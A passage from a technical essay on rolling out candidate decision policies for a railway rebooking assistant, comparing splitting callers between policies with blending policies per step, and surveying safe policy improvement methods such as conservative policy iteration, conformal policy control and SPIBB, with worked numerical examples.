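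Unlike Kelly's gambler, who learns nothing from one bet about the next, the railway can test a candidate in one batch and use the result in the next. A small share can therefore be worthwhile even for a candidate that is worse than the baseline on average. If the odds are reversed, the candidate is good with a probability of only 40% and its expected growth rate is 0.90. Over two batches, the baseline alone multiplies the crowd by 1.10. If the railway gives everyone the candidate in the first batch and then keeps whichever policy is better, the expected factor is 1.22. If it gives only 5% of callers the candidate in the first batch and then keeps the better policy, the expected factor is 1.29. With 10,000 callers, that 5% is 500 people, which is plenty to tell a growth rate of 1.5 from one of 0.5, so testing the candidate on everyone would not help the railway choose better. The small share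 therefore gives a larger expected crowd, which makes it worthwhile even without any aversion to risk.

### Splitting the crowd or tossing a coin

The company could instead give the candidate to the whole crowd with a probability of 18%. The expected growth rate would again be 1.059, but the crowd would halve with a probability of about 7%, so the worst case would still be 0.5. If the probability of giving everyone the candidate were 21%, the expected log growth would be 0.031, less than that of the baseline alone.

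A general result in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) explains the difference. A risk measure is convex if blending two uncertain outcomes never produces more risk than the weighted average of their separate risks. For any convex measure that depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, a blend is never riskier than a lottery that picks one of the two outcomes with the same weights as probabilities. A portfolio is such a blend, because its growth rate is the weighted average of its members' growth rates. If the company can set the shares freely, it gains nothing by also choosing at random.

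One example uses conditional value at risk, set here to the average loss in the worse half of cases. One option loses 1 for certain, and the other loses 2 with 25% probability and otherwise nothing. Both have a risk of 1. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss raises the risk to 1.25, while splitting the stake equally between them leaves it at 1.

For many common measures, including expected utility, value at risk and the combination of mean and variance, Delage and colleagues show that choosing between options at random can never lower the risk below that of the safer option. Mean semi-variance is one of the exceptions they find. It takes the average squared shortfall below the expected gain and subtracts the expected gain, so lower scores are better. In their example, a manager has to pick one of five projects with independent results, and the best single choice scores −0.53. If she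 instead draws Project 1 with a probability of 81% and Project 4 with 19%, the score improves to −0.69. Dividing her budget between the two projects in those proportions would improve the score further, to −0.79, but the example doesn't allow this.

The appendix of *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) contains another such case. One option has a 10% chance of costing 5, and the other has a 50% chance of costing 1.4. The risk measure is the higher of two scores, one that gives extra weight to the worst tenth of outcomes and one that averages the worse half. Both options have a risk of 1.4, the first because of its worst tenth and the second because of its worse half. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss lowers the risk to 1.2. Taking half of each option would lower it to 1.13 if the two costs are independent.

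A lottery is also hard to stick to. If the manager draws Project 1, which scores −0.52, she would do better to ignore the draw and take Project 2 at −0.53. Delage and colleagues point out this inconsistency. A company that divides its users has no comparable reason to abandon its plan, because it learns nothing from dividing them.

However, if the railway assigns callers at random, each caller still takes a gamble, with an 18% chance of reaching the candidate. If the candidate is bad, the 1,800 callers who reach it fare as badly as they would if everyone had it. The portfolio limits the company's risk by limiting how many people receive bad service, but it does not improve that service. Where a single failure can do serious harm, as in a drug trial, a small share does not by itself make a candidate acceptable.

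### Candidates that fail together

With more than one candidate, the company can spread its risk over them. Suppose it has two candidates with the same expected value, each with a standard deviation of $s$ in what the company believes about that value, and a correlation of $r$ between the errors. If each candidate serves half of the users, the standard deviation of the portfolio's value is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}.$$

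At a correlation of 0, this is $0.71s$. At 0.8, it is $0.95s$, so the second candidate removes only about 5% of the spread. More candidates hardly help, because with $n$ equal shares the standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}},$$

which never falls below $s\sqrt{r}$, or $0.89s$ at a correlation of 0.8.

In the railway example, the company could split the candidate's 18% share between two candidates with the same odds. The worst case would still be 0.95, but it would occur only if both candidates are bad. The probability of that is 16% if they are independent and 35% if their correlation is 0.8, compared with 40% for a single candidate. A second candidate also increases growth, but by less if the two are correlated. With two independent candidates, the growth-optimal share is about 21% each, and the advantage in log growth over the baseline doubles from 0.005 to 0.010 per batch.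 At a correlation of 0.8, the optimal combined share is only about 24%, and the advantage is 11% larger than with one candidate.

Candidates trained on the same batch are likely to have highly correlated errors. Suppose last month's assistant sometimes skipped reading back the travel date, and by chance most of those callers were commuters, who rarely get the date wrong. The logs then make skipping look safer than it is, so any candidate trained on them will tend to skip the read-back too often, whichever algorithm produced it. Off-policy evaluation on the same logs won't reveal the problem, because it relies on the same skewed sample of callers.

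Training each candidate on its own half of the logs makes their errors more independent, but it also halves the data each one learns from. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, each candidate's standard deviation rises to $1.41s$. Averaging the two brings it back to $s$, the same as for one candidate trained on all the logs. The company could estimate how much of the correlation comes from chance in the logs by retraining both candidates on resampled logs, but resampling would not reveal an error about something the logs never recorded.

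Diversification works best when the candidate policies succeed under different circumstances. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) give an extreme example in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They object that earlier safe methods either adopt a new policy outright or return to the baseline, and they look for a policy guaranteed to improve on the baseline under every model of the environment that fits the data. Their example has two such models and two possible changes to the baseline, with these returns:

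| | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Change A | 3 | 1 |
| Change B | 2 | 2 |

Change A improves on the baseline by 1 under model 1 and by 0 under model 2, and the figures are reversed for change B. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, cannot guarantee any improvement, but a policy that picks A or B with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2. Petrik and his co-authors conclude that an optimal policy may have to randomise, and that no constant factor limits how much the company loses by insisting on a deterministic one. In the formula above, the two improvements have a correlation of −1, and giving each change a half share removes the spread completely.

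Petrik and colleagues judge a policy by its expected return and randomize within a single policy. In this example, only one choice is in doubt, so a company gets the same guarantee by sending half of its callers each way. With thousands of callers, its actual average return is also close to the expected return.

The result does not extend to a portfolio of one known baseline and one uncertain candidate. In the railway example, the guaranteed growth rate is $1.05 - 0.55w$, which is highest when the candidate's share $w$ is zero. Adjusting that share controls the size of the possible loss but never raises the guarantee above that of the baseline alone. To raise it, the company needs at least two candidates that fail under different circumstances.

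The exact problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's behaviour as known exactly, because the baseline often collected the data. The approximation also removes the benefit of randomising, because in their model every untested action can turn out badly at once.

Delage and colleagues obtain a related result for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue. She may be certain to lose whichever colour she names, but if she picks the colour by tossing a coin, she has an even chance whatever the mix. They prove that for practically any risk measure based on the worst plausible probabilities, some decision problem exists in which randomising strictly helps. The proof does not establish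 that a given service has such a problem. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) lists later work on when randomising helps, including an analysis of when a shop can raise its worst-case expected revenue by randomising its product range.

In a variant of the five-project example with uncertain probabilities, the best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million, and a random choice among three projects guarantees $1.48 million. The improvement is so large because the example limits the total error in the probabilities, so the worst case can fully affect only one project at a time. A company with three candidate policies trained on the same logs can't assume such a limit.

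### Limits on average harm

An operator may also want to limit risks other than losing users. Suppose the railway has a careful policy that rebooks 70% of callers and puts 1% on a train for the wrong day, and a fast policy that rebooks 80% but misbooks 9%. If the company accepts a misbooking rate of at most 3%, it can't use the fast policy for everyone, but it can use it for 25% of callers and the careful policy for the rest, which rebooks 72.5% overall.

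Mathematicians study such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, in which a policy must maximise one expected quantity while keeping others within limits. Without the limits, some deterministic policy is always optimal in the standard setting. With $m$ limits, the optimum may require a mixture, but mixing at most $m+1$ deterministic policies is enough. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González-Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) proves this bound for costs averaged over the long run, and *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) proves it for total costs, both under mild conditions.

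Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its misbooking rate on the horizontal axis and its rebooking rate on the vertical axis. With finitely many situations and actions, the achievable points form a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The 3% limit rules out every point to the right of the vertical line at 3%. The best remaining point is either a corner or the point where that line crosses the polygon's upper edge. An edge joins two corners, so mixing at most two deterministic policies is enough. Each further limit adds a dimension to the plot and at most one more policy to the mix.

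*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the bound to $r+1$ policies, where $r$ is the number of independent constraints that bind at the optimum. If the fast policy misbooked only 2% of callers, the railway would not need a portfolio to stay within its limit. Matching the return and constraint values of an arbitrary policy can take more policies than reaching an optimum. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* that $d+1$ deterministic policies suffice to match $d$ expected quantities. With $m$ constraints plus the return, $d$ is $m+1$, so $m+2$ policies suffice. An optimal policy needs one fewer because it lies on the boundary of what is achievable. A single policy that randomises between actions can also be optimal, and according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* it needs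 at most $m$ more actions than a deterministic one.

These theorems imply that a portfolio can be small, but they assume that the operator knows the environment and can therefore find the right corners.

Le and colleagues construct a mixture from a fixed set of recorded data instead. Their algorithm assigns a weight to each kind of harm and trains the policy with the lowest weighted total. It then estimates the policy's harm by off-policy evaluation, raises the weights on harms that exceed their limits, lowers the others, and trains again. For the railway, the fast policy has the lower total when one misbooking counts for less than 1.25 rebookings, and the careful policy does when it counts for more. No weight produces a single policy with a misbooking rate of 3%, so the weight moves back and forth around 1.25, and the algorithm produces the fast policy in roughly a quarter of the rounds.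 It returns all the policies it has trained, in equal shares, so the fast policy makes up about 25% of the mixture. To run the mixture, they draw one policy at random and follow it.

The mixture can contain far more policies than the theorems require. Le and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after at most

$$\frac{16B^2G^2\log(m+1)}{\omega^2}$$

rounds, where $B$ is a cap on the prices, $G$ is the largest possible constraint cost, and $\omega$ is the gap from the optimum, as estimated from the data, at which the algorithm stops. With one constraint, $B=2$, $G=1$ and $\omega=0.1$, the bound is about 4,400 policies where two would be enough. Many of them may be near-duplicates, which a company would want to merge before running the rest side by side.

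They tested the method on a small navigation task with a safety limit and on simulated car racing with limits on lane keeping and smooth driving, and report strong results. In both cases, the dataset used to train the policies also has to supply the estimates of their harm. A railway that relied on such estimates could easily give the fast policy the wrong share of callers. If that policy misbooks 15% of its callers instead of the estimated 9%, a portfolio that gives it 25% of callers misbooks 4.5% of all callers, and the company discovers this only after the batch has run.

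## Should policies be divided between users or blended within each decision?

In the portfolios described so far, the company draws one policy at the start of each call and follows it to the end. This is an episodic mixture. In a step mixture, the company instead averages the action probabilities of its policies at every step, so in situation $s$ it takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

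This amounts to drawing a policy afresh before every choice. If the candidate has a weight of 18%, an episodic mixture gives it 18% of the callers, while a step mixture gives it about 18% of the choices in every call. (Two exploration algorithms, EpsMix and StepMix, use one kind of mixture each.)

A two-step task shows how much this choice can matter. At each step the program goes left or right, and it earns 1 if it makes the same move twice and 0 otherwise. A policy that always goes left earns 1, and so does one that always goes right. An even episodic mixture of the two also earns 1, because every episode is either left-left or right-right. An even step mixture produces all four sequences equally often, and only two of them earn 1, so it averages 0.5.

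Some choices in real services have to match in this way. One version of the railway assistant might ask for the booking number and search by number, while another asks for the caller's name and searches by name. Both work, but an assistant that asks for the number and then searches by name finds nothing.

The return of a mixture is therefore the weighted average of its members' returns only if the company divides its users among the policies. A step mixture can do worse than every member, as in this example, or better than every member. If the task rewarded changing direction instead, both policies would get 0 and the even step mixture would get 0.5.

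Blending also weakens the guarantee that doesn't depend on an estimate of the candidate's quality. If 9.5% of callers get the candidate, the railway's growth rate is at least 0.95 even if none of them ever call again. In a step mixture with the same weight and five choices per call, only $0.905^5$, or 61%, of callers avoid the candidate, and the guaranteed growth rate falls to 0.64. To get back to 0.95, the railway would have to cut the candidate's weight to 2%.

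### A single policy with the same expected return

The main theoretical objection to portfolios is that some single policy always earns the same expected return. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove this using a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each situation:

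$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big].$$

A policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the average reward for its situation and action. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return.

A Markovian policy is one that looks only at the current situation and remembers nothing else. A portfolio is not Markovian, because what happens next also depends on which policy the company drew at the start. The theorem states that a Markovian policy with the same occupancy measure nevertheless exists. With finitely many situations and actions, it is

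$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu^\pi(s)},$$

where $\mu^\pi(s)$ counts all visits to $s$. The theorem requires a technical condition on the number of visits, which always holds when the discount factor is below 1.

The result is older than the 2022 paper. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with proving it for discounted problems in 1988. Laroche and his co-authors had found it only in unpublished lecture notes, and their version also covers problems without discounting.

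In the two-step task, the program can be in three situations: at the start, after a left move or after a right move. The even portfolio makes these choices, in visits per episode:

| Situation | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After left | 0.5 | 0 |
| After right | 0 | 0.5 |

Dividing each row by its total gives a policy that tosses a coin at the start and then repeats its first move. It earns 1, just as the portfolio does. (This works because the situation records the first move. If it didn't, the reward would depend on more than the current situation and action, and the theorem would not apply.)

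For a portfolio of Markovian policies, the formula becomes

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(s)}.$$

The equivalent single policy is a step mixture whose weights in each situation depend on how often each policy leads to it. If 30% of the candidate's callers end up demanding a human clerk, compared with 5% of the baseline's, then a candidate that handles 18% of callers accounts for 57% of those who make that demand, so the single policy has to give the candidate's choices a weight of 57% in that situation.

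To calculate that weight, the company needs to know how often the candidate will drive callers to demand a clerk, which is the sort of thing it wants to learn by running the candidate. The equivalent policy also differs between environments. A single policy built on the assumption that the candidate is good will not match the portfolio if the candidate is bad, or vice versa, and the company wanted a portfolio because it didn't know which was true.

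A single policy can avoid this problem if it remembers the call so far. At each step, it weights each member of the portfolio by its share times the probability that the member would have taken all the actions taken so far. The environment's probabilities cancel out, so this policy produces exactly the same distribution of calls as the portfolio in any environment. But drawing one policy at the start of each call gives the same result with less work.

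### What equal occupancy leaves out

Two policies with the same occupancy measure can give users very different experiences. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one situation and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. A policy that continues a fixed number of times and then stops always produces episodes of the same length, but under the equivalent Markovian policy the length varies at random.

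For the railway, this could be an assistant that asks every caller exactly four questions and then connects them to a clerk. Without discounting, the equivalent Markovian policy connects the caller with 20% probability at every step. It also asks four questions on average, but a fifth of callers get none and 11% get ten or more. The two policies have the same expected return, but their growth rates differ if ten questions are enough to make people give up on the service. Laroche and Tachet des Combes's own argument about enrolment is therefore a reason not to treat the two policies as interchangeable.

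The theorem is most useful to an operator after the batch has run. Many guarantees for offline learning, including those for safe policy improvement, assume that a single Markovian policy collected the data, and a portfolio violates that assumption. Laroche and colleagues show that the safe improvement guarantee still holds, because an analyst can treat the pooled data as if the equivalent policy had collected them. The analyst estimates that policy by counting actions in each situation, giving later steps less weight according to the discount factor because unweighted counts would bias the estimate.

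But the guarantee is then relative to the portfolio's average, which a poor candidate lowers. If the baseline rebooks 70% of its callers and a candidate with an 18% share rebooks 50%, the average is 66.4%. A new policy that is certain to reach 66.4% may still be worse than the baseline.

### Measuring, withdrawing and bearing the risk

Dividing users makes it much easier to measure the candidate. With 10,000 callers and an 18% share, the company observes 1,800 complete calls under the candidate. In a step mixture with five choices per call, the candidate makes all five choices in only about two of the 10,000 calls, so the company would need off-policy evaluation to judge the candidate alone.

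If a company divides its users between policies and the candidate policy turns out to be poor, it can withdraw that policy and already knows how the others perform. With a blended policy, the company learns mainly how the blend performs. Removing one policy from the blend changes the situations in which the others have to act, so the earlier results no longer show how the remaining policies perform together.

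Blending does have one advantage for learning, since it can try action sequences that no single policy in the mixture would. In the two-step task, the episodic mixture never tries left-right, so if that sequence had a reward of 5, nobody would find out. A step mixture would try it in a quarter of all episodes.

The two mixtures also distribute harm differently. In an episodic mixture, a caller who gets a bad candidate bears all of the risk, and a caller who gets the baseline bears none. In a step mixture everybody bears some. Which of these harms fewer people depends on how many bad choices it takes to ruin a call. Suppose that each choice by a bad candidate is harmful, the candidate has a share or weight of 18%, and each call contains five choices:

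| Bad choices needed to ruin a call | Calls ruined, episodic mixture | Calls ruined, step mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 2 | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 18% | 4% |

Blending ruins fewer calls only if callers can tolerate two bad choices. If a single mistake puts somebody on the wrong train, dividing callers between policies is much safer.

### Blending as a cautious step

Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002, improves a policy gradually with a step mixture. It gives a candidate policy a small weight $w$, treats the blend as the new baseline and repeats.

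The method judges a candidate by its advantage. The advantage of an action is how much the expected return rises if the program takes that action once and then goes back to the baseline. Let $\bar A$ be the candidate's average advantage over the situations in which the baseline normally finds itself, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest size, positive or negative, of the candidate's expected advantage in any situation. Then

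$$J_{\text{blend}} - J_{\text{baseline}} \;\ge\; \frac{w}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2w\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-w)}\right).$$

Until the candidate makes its first choice in an episode, the program encounters the same situations as under the baseline, so that choice brings the average advantage $\bar A$. Afterwards the program may be in unfamiliar situations, for which the bound uses the worst case. The probability that the candidate has already made a choice by step $t$ is $1-(1-w)^t$, which is small when $w$ is small. The gain is therefore proportional to $w$, while the penalty is roughly proportional to $w^2$. If $\bar A$ is positive, a small enough weight improves on the baseline.

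The weight may have to be very small. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\bar A = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the guaranteed improvement is positive only for weights below 1.2% and peaks at 0.6%.

This method also misses improvements that require several changes at once. In the two-step task, if the baseline always goes left, the candidate always goes right, and the reward for right-right is raised to 2, the candidate earns twice as much as the baseline. But one move in each direction earns nothing, so the candidate's average advantage is negative and the method rejects it. At a weight of 10%, the step mixture earns 0.83, while a portfolio that gives the candidate 10% of episodes earns 1.1.

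Sohn, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *BRPO*, address the small steps. They point out that the standard bound is loose because its penalty depends on the worst situation anywhere, so one rare situation can hold back changes everywhere else. Their method, batch residual policy optimisation, lets the weight $\lambda$ depend on both the situation and the action:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \big(1-\lambda(s,a)\big)\,\pi_b(a\mid s) + \lambda(s,a)\,\pi_c(a\mid s).$$

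Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $\pi_c$ is the candidate, and the weights must make the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The railway could follow the candidate closely for calls from commuters with one booking, which come thousands of times a month, but hardly at all for requests to rebook a school trip.

The method learns the candidate and the weights together by maximising a lower bound on the improvement,

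$$J_\pi - J_b \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(G - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D\,\max_{s_0} H(s_0)\right).$$

$G$ is the average gain from the changes, $D$ measures how far the blend departs from the baseline, and $H(s_0)$ measures how much those departures could matter in episodes starting from $s_0$. All three are averages over situations the baseline visits, so the company can estimate them from existing logs.

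Checking every starting situation is impractical in a large problem, so Sohn and colleagues replace the maximum with an average. An average can be smaller than the maximum, so the quantity they optimise may indicate more improvement than the bound supports. They report state-of-the-art performance on several tasks.

### Capping how far the new policy can depart

Both of these methods require the operator to translate the limit "at most 6% of callers on the wrong train" into a weight or a penalty. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limit and uses data from the safe policy to calculate how far the new policy may depart from the safe one.

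Suppose the safe assistant reads the travel date back in 80% of calls and the new one does so in 10%. The method then has four steps.

1. Cap the new probabilities. For each action, take the smaller of the new policy's probability and $c$ times the safe policy's. With a cap of $c = 0.5$, reading back gets $\min(0.1,\ 0.4) = 0.1$, and skipping gets $\min(0.9,\ 0.1) = 0.1$.
2. Renormalise. The two numbers add up to 0.2, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.
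3. Calibrate the cap. Estimate from recorded calls how much harm each cap would cause, and choose the largest one that stays within the limit.
4. Act by rejection sampling. Draw actions from one of the two policies and discard some of them at random, so that the remaining ones have the right probabilities.

In this example, any cap up to 0.125 returns the safe policy, and any cap of 4.5 or more returns the new one. The cap does not directly limit the final probabilities, because renormalising can raise them again. At a cap of 0.5, the assistant still skips the read-back 2.5 times as often as the safe policy does.

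Capping is much stricter than averaging for actions that the safe policy rarely takes. If the safe policy takes an action once in 1,000 calls and the new policy takes it half the time, a step mixture with an 18% weight takes it in 9% of calls. With only one alternative action and a cap of 1, the capped policy takes it in 0.2% of calls. If the safe policy never takes an action, its probability stays at zero under capping, so capping can't help a company whose assistant has always read the date back.

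The calibration step reweights old calls according to how much more or less often the capped policy would take the same action. Say the company has 1,000 recorded calls. The assistant read the date back in 800 of them, with 8 wrong bookings, and skipped it in 200, with 20 wrong bookings. At a cap of 0.5, each call with a read-back counts $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times, and each call without one counts $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times. The method then adds one imaginary call that has the largest weight and goes wrong:

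$$\frac{8 \times 0.625 + 20 \times 2.5 + 2.5}{800 \times 0.625 + 200 \times 2.5 + 2.5} \approx 5.7\%.$$

This is within a 6% limit. With a tenth as much data in the same proportions, the imaginary call carries more weight, the estimate rises to 7.8%, and the company has to use a smaller cap.

The search starts with the smallest cap and stops at the first one that exceeds the limit, even if a larger cap would pass. Prinster and colleagues explain that choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data understate by chance.

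To use rejection sampling, the company can draw an action from the safe policy and keep it with probability $\min\big(1,\ \pi_{\text{new}}/(c\,\pi_{\text{safe}})\big)$, drawing again if it is rejected. It keeps a quarter of the proposed read-backs and all of the proposed skips. Since $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, the two actions come out equally often, after 2.5 proposals on average. This is unnecessary with two actions, because their probabilities are easy to renormalise directly. Rejection sampling is useful when the action is a whole paragraph from a language model, because it avoids the impossible task of adding up the probabilities of all possible paragraphs.

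The resulting guarantee limits the expected harm to

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\ B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the operator's limit, $B$ is the largest possible harm from one action, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. With a limit of 6%, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the expected rate is at most 6.9%. The theory also assumes that the choice of policy doesn't affect which situations arise. That is reasonable for the first choice in a phone call but not for the second, so capping each choice separately would not guarantee anything about the call as a whole.

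Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments.

- **Medical answers.** They split answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo into single claims and removed those below a confidence threshold. Over 25 random splits of the data, the proportion of false claims among those kept was at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This tests their calibration theory on a threshold, and involves no blending of policies.
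- **Choosing training data.** On three datasets, covering a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use, a program chose which records to learn from under an artificial constraint. The method kept violations at the target of 20% while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without any control.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. With limits above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

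The last result supports the claim that limiting risk can speed up learning, but a limit of 60% is far looser than any service would set for harm to its users. A violation in this experiment wastes one evaluation.

### Limiting the average or limiting the chance of failure

The guarantee in conformal policy control is an average over possible calibration data. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the method produces a policy with a risk of 1% for nine calibration sets out of ten and 41% for the tenth. The average risk is 5%, which meets the limit, but a company with the tenth set would be using a policy with a risk of 41%.

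Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead limit the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{risk} > \alpha) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, this rules out the example above, where the risk exceeds the limit 10% of the time. It does not limit how bad the remaining failures are, so a method that produced a policy with a 41% risk 5% of the time would still qualify.

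Their method estimates the risk of every policy in a finite set and adds the same safety margin to each estimate. With probability $1-\delta$, the margin covers the largest underestimate in the set. The company can then choose any policy whose estimate plus margin is within the limit. If none qualifies, it returns to a known safe policy. Guo and colleagues find the margin by multiplying each record's contribution to the error by a random number, noting the largest resulting error across all policies, and repeating this many times.

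This stronger guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of rounds grows, so a service that has just launched can't rely on it. The average guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, but only with exact weights, which take far too long to compute. Guo and colleagues point out that Prinster and colleagues use approximate weights in practice and do not establish how these relate to the exact ones.

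In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model, the new method had the lowest risk of the methods compared and kept failures within the allowed probability. The cancer test limited missed cancers to 4% with $\delta = 10\%$. It began with 50 records and added 20 per round. In a fourth test, on medical claims, the average-based method was less cautious but did not meet the probability limit. Only the cancer and stock tests updated the policy using the data it had collected, as a multi-batch service would.

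A company can also combine capping with dividing by giving the capped policy to only some of its callers. In the read-back example, the safe policy books 2.8% of callers on the wrong day, the new one 9.1% and the capped one 5.5%. Giving 18% of callers the new policy would raise the overall rate to 3.9%, while giving them the capped policy would raise it to 3.3%. If the capped policy turns out to be worse than the calibration data suggested, the other 82% of callers never encounter it.

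## Which policies can be picked for the portfolio from batch data alone?

A single retraining can produce dozens of candidates, one for each combination of algorithm and settings, and the company can try only a few of them on callers. The obvious method, estimating each candidate's value from the logs and taking those with the highest estimates, tends to pick candidates whose estimates are too high.

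Suppose the railway trains 20 candidates that would each rebook 70% of callers, exactly like the baseline. It estimates each value with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the errors are independent. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 75.6%, and the top three will average 74.4%. The company expects a clear improvement and gets none. (Errors that all the candidates share, because they learned from the same logs, come on top of this.)

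Noise in the estimates can also lead to the wrong candidate being picked. If one candidate rebooks 72% of callers and its estimate has a standard error of 1 point, while another rebooks 65% with a standard error of 10 points, the worse candidate gets the higher estimate about one time in four. Estimates are usually noisiest for policies that differ most from the one that collected the data, so those policies are the most likely to be picked by luck.

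### Searching on one part of the logs and testing on another

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. The operator sets a minimum value for the new policy and a probability $\delta$, and the method returns a policy whose value is below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$.

To keep that guarantee, the method must avoid testing many candidates on the same data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe a search that considers two policies and accepts either one if it passes. If each test wrongly passes a bad policy 5% of the time, the search can accept a bad policy up to 10% of the time. With 20 bad candidates and independent errors, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

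The method therefore tests a single candidate on data that played no part in choosing it:

1. **Split.** Set aside a fifth of the recorded episodes for the search and keep the rest for the test.
2. **Search.** Use the smaller part to find the policy with the highest predicted value among those predicted to pass the test.
3. **Test.** Calculate a lower bound on that policy's value from the larger part. If the bound reaches the floor, return the policy. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

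To calculate the bound, the method multiplies the return of each recorded call by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the same actions. If $\hat V$ is the average of these weighted returns over $n$ calls and $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation, one version of the bound is

$$\hat V - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t$ is the usual multiplier from Student's t-test, about 1.645 for a large sample and $\delta = 5\%$.

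Suppose the railway sets a floor of 70% and uses 8,000 of its 10,000 calls for testing. A candidate with an estimate of 74% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a lower bound of 70.3%, so it passes. If the candidate differs more from the old policy, a few calls carry very large weights and the standard deviation might be 4 points. The bound is then 66.6%, which is below the floor, so the company keeps the baseline.

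The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Theocharous and colleagues compared it with a concentration inequality, which makes no such assumption, and with a bootstrap, which resamples the data and treats the result as the true distribution. They tested all three on a skewed distribution like that of weighted returns, with an allowed error rate of 5%. The concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, so it was far too cautious. The t-test was too cautious for small samples, and the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

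A company may want several candidates to pass so that it can build a portfolio. It could test three on the same data and allow each an error probability of $\delta/3$, which keeps the total at 5%. This widens the safety margin by about 29%, so the candidate that passed with a lower bound of 70.3% would now have a lower bound of 69.2% and fail.

With little data, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the smaller part but fail the test. Theocharous and colleagues counter this by searching only among step mixtures of a new policy and the initial one. If the new policy has a weight of 50% and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture can take it between 20% and 70% of the time. They choose the weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the search data and checks the result on the rest.

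They also describe Daedalus, a version for repeated batches. It keeps a list of all the policies that have passed and collects each batch with the one that looks best. A company could instead run several policies from the list at once. The error probability $\delta$ applies to each round, so the risk of ever admitting a bad policy can be as high as $k\delta$ after $k$ rounds. At 5% a round, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

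Theocharous and colleagues tested a variant of Daedalus on a simulator built from a large company's website data, where the program chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor. With the bootstrap, it could certify improvements after as few as 50 visitors. This result is hard to accept as stated, because random choices lead to a click only about 0.38% of the time, so 50 visitors would produce about four clicks.

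All these tests also assume that the next batch of users will resemble the last. Theocharous and colleagues estimated that one policy's click rate on a hotel and entertainment company's website fell from 10% to almost zero and then recovered within several days. A candidate tested on a few days when its click rate was high could pass easily and then fail in use.

### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

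Another approach prevents the new policy from relying on sparse data. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, counts how often each pair of situation and action appears in the logs. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy takes that action in that situation with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

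Suppose the railway has 100 records of callers who want to travel with a bicycle:

| | Offer the next train | Offer a later train with bicycle space | Hand over to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Callers rebooked | 32 (50%) | 20 (62.5%) | 4 (100%) |
| Baseline's probability | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would transfer every such caller to a clerk based on only four calls. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB keeps transferring 4% of them to a clerk and offers the other 96% the later train.

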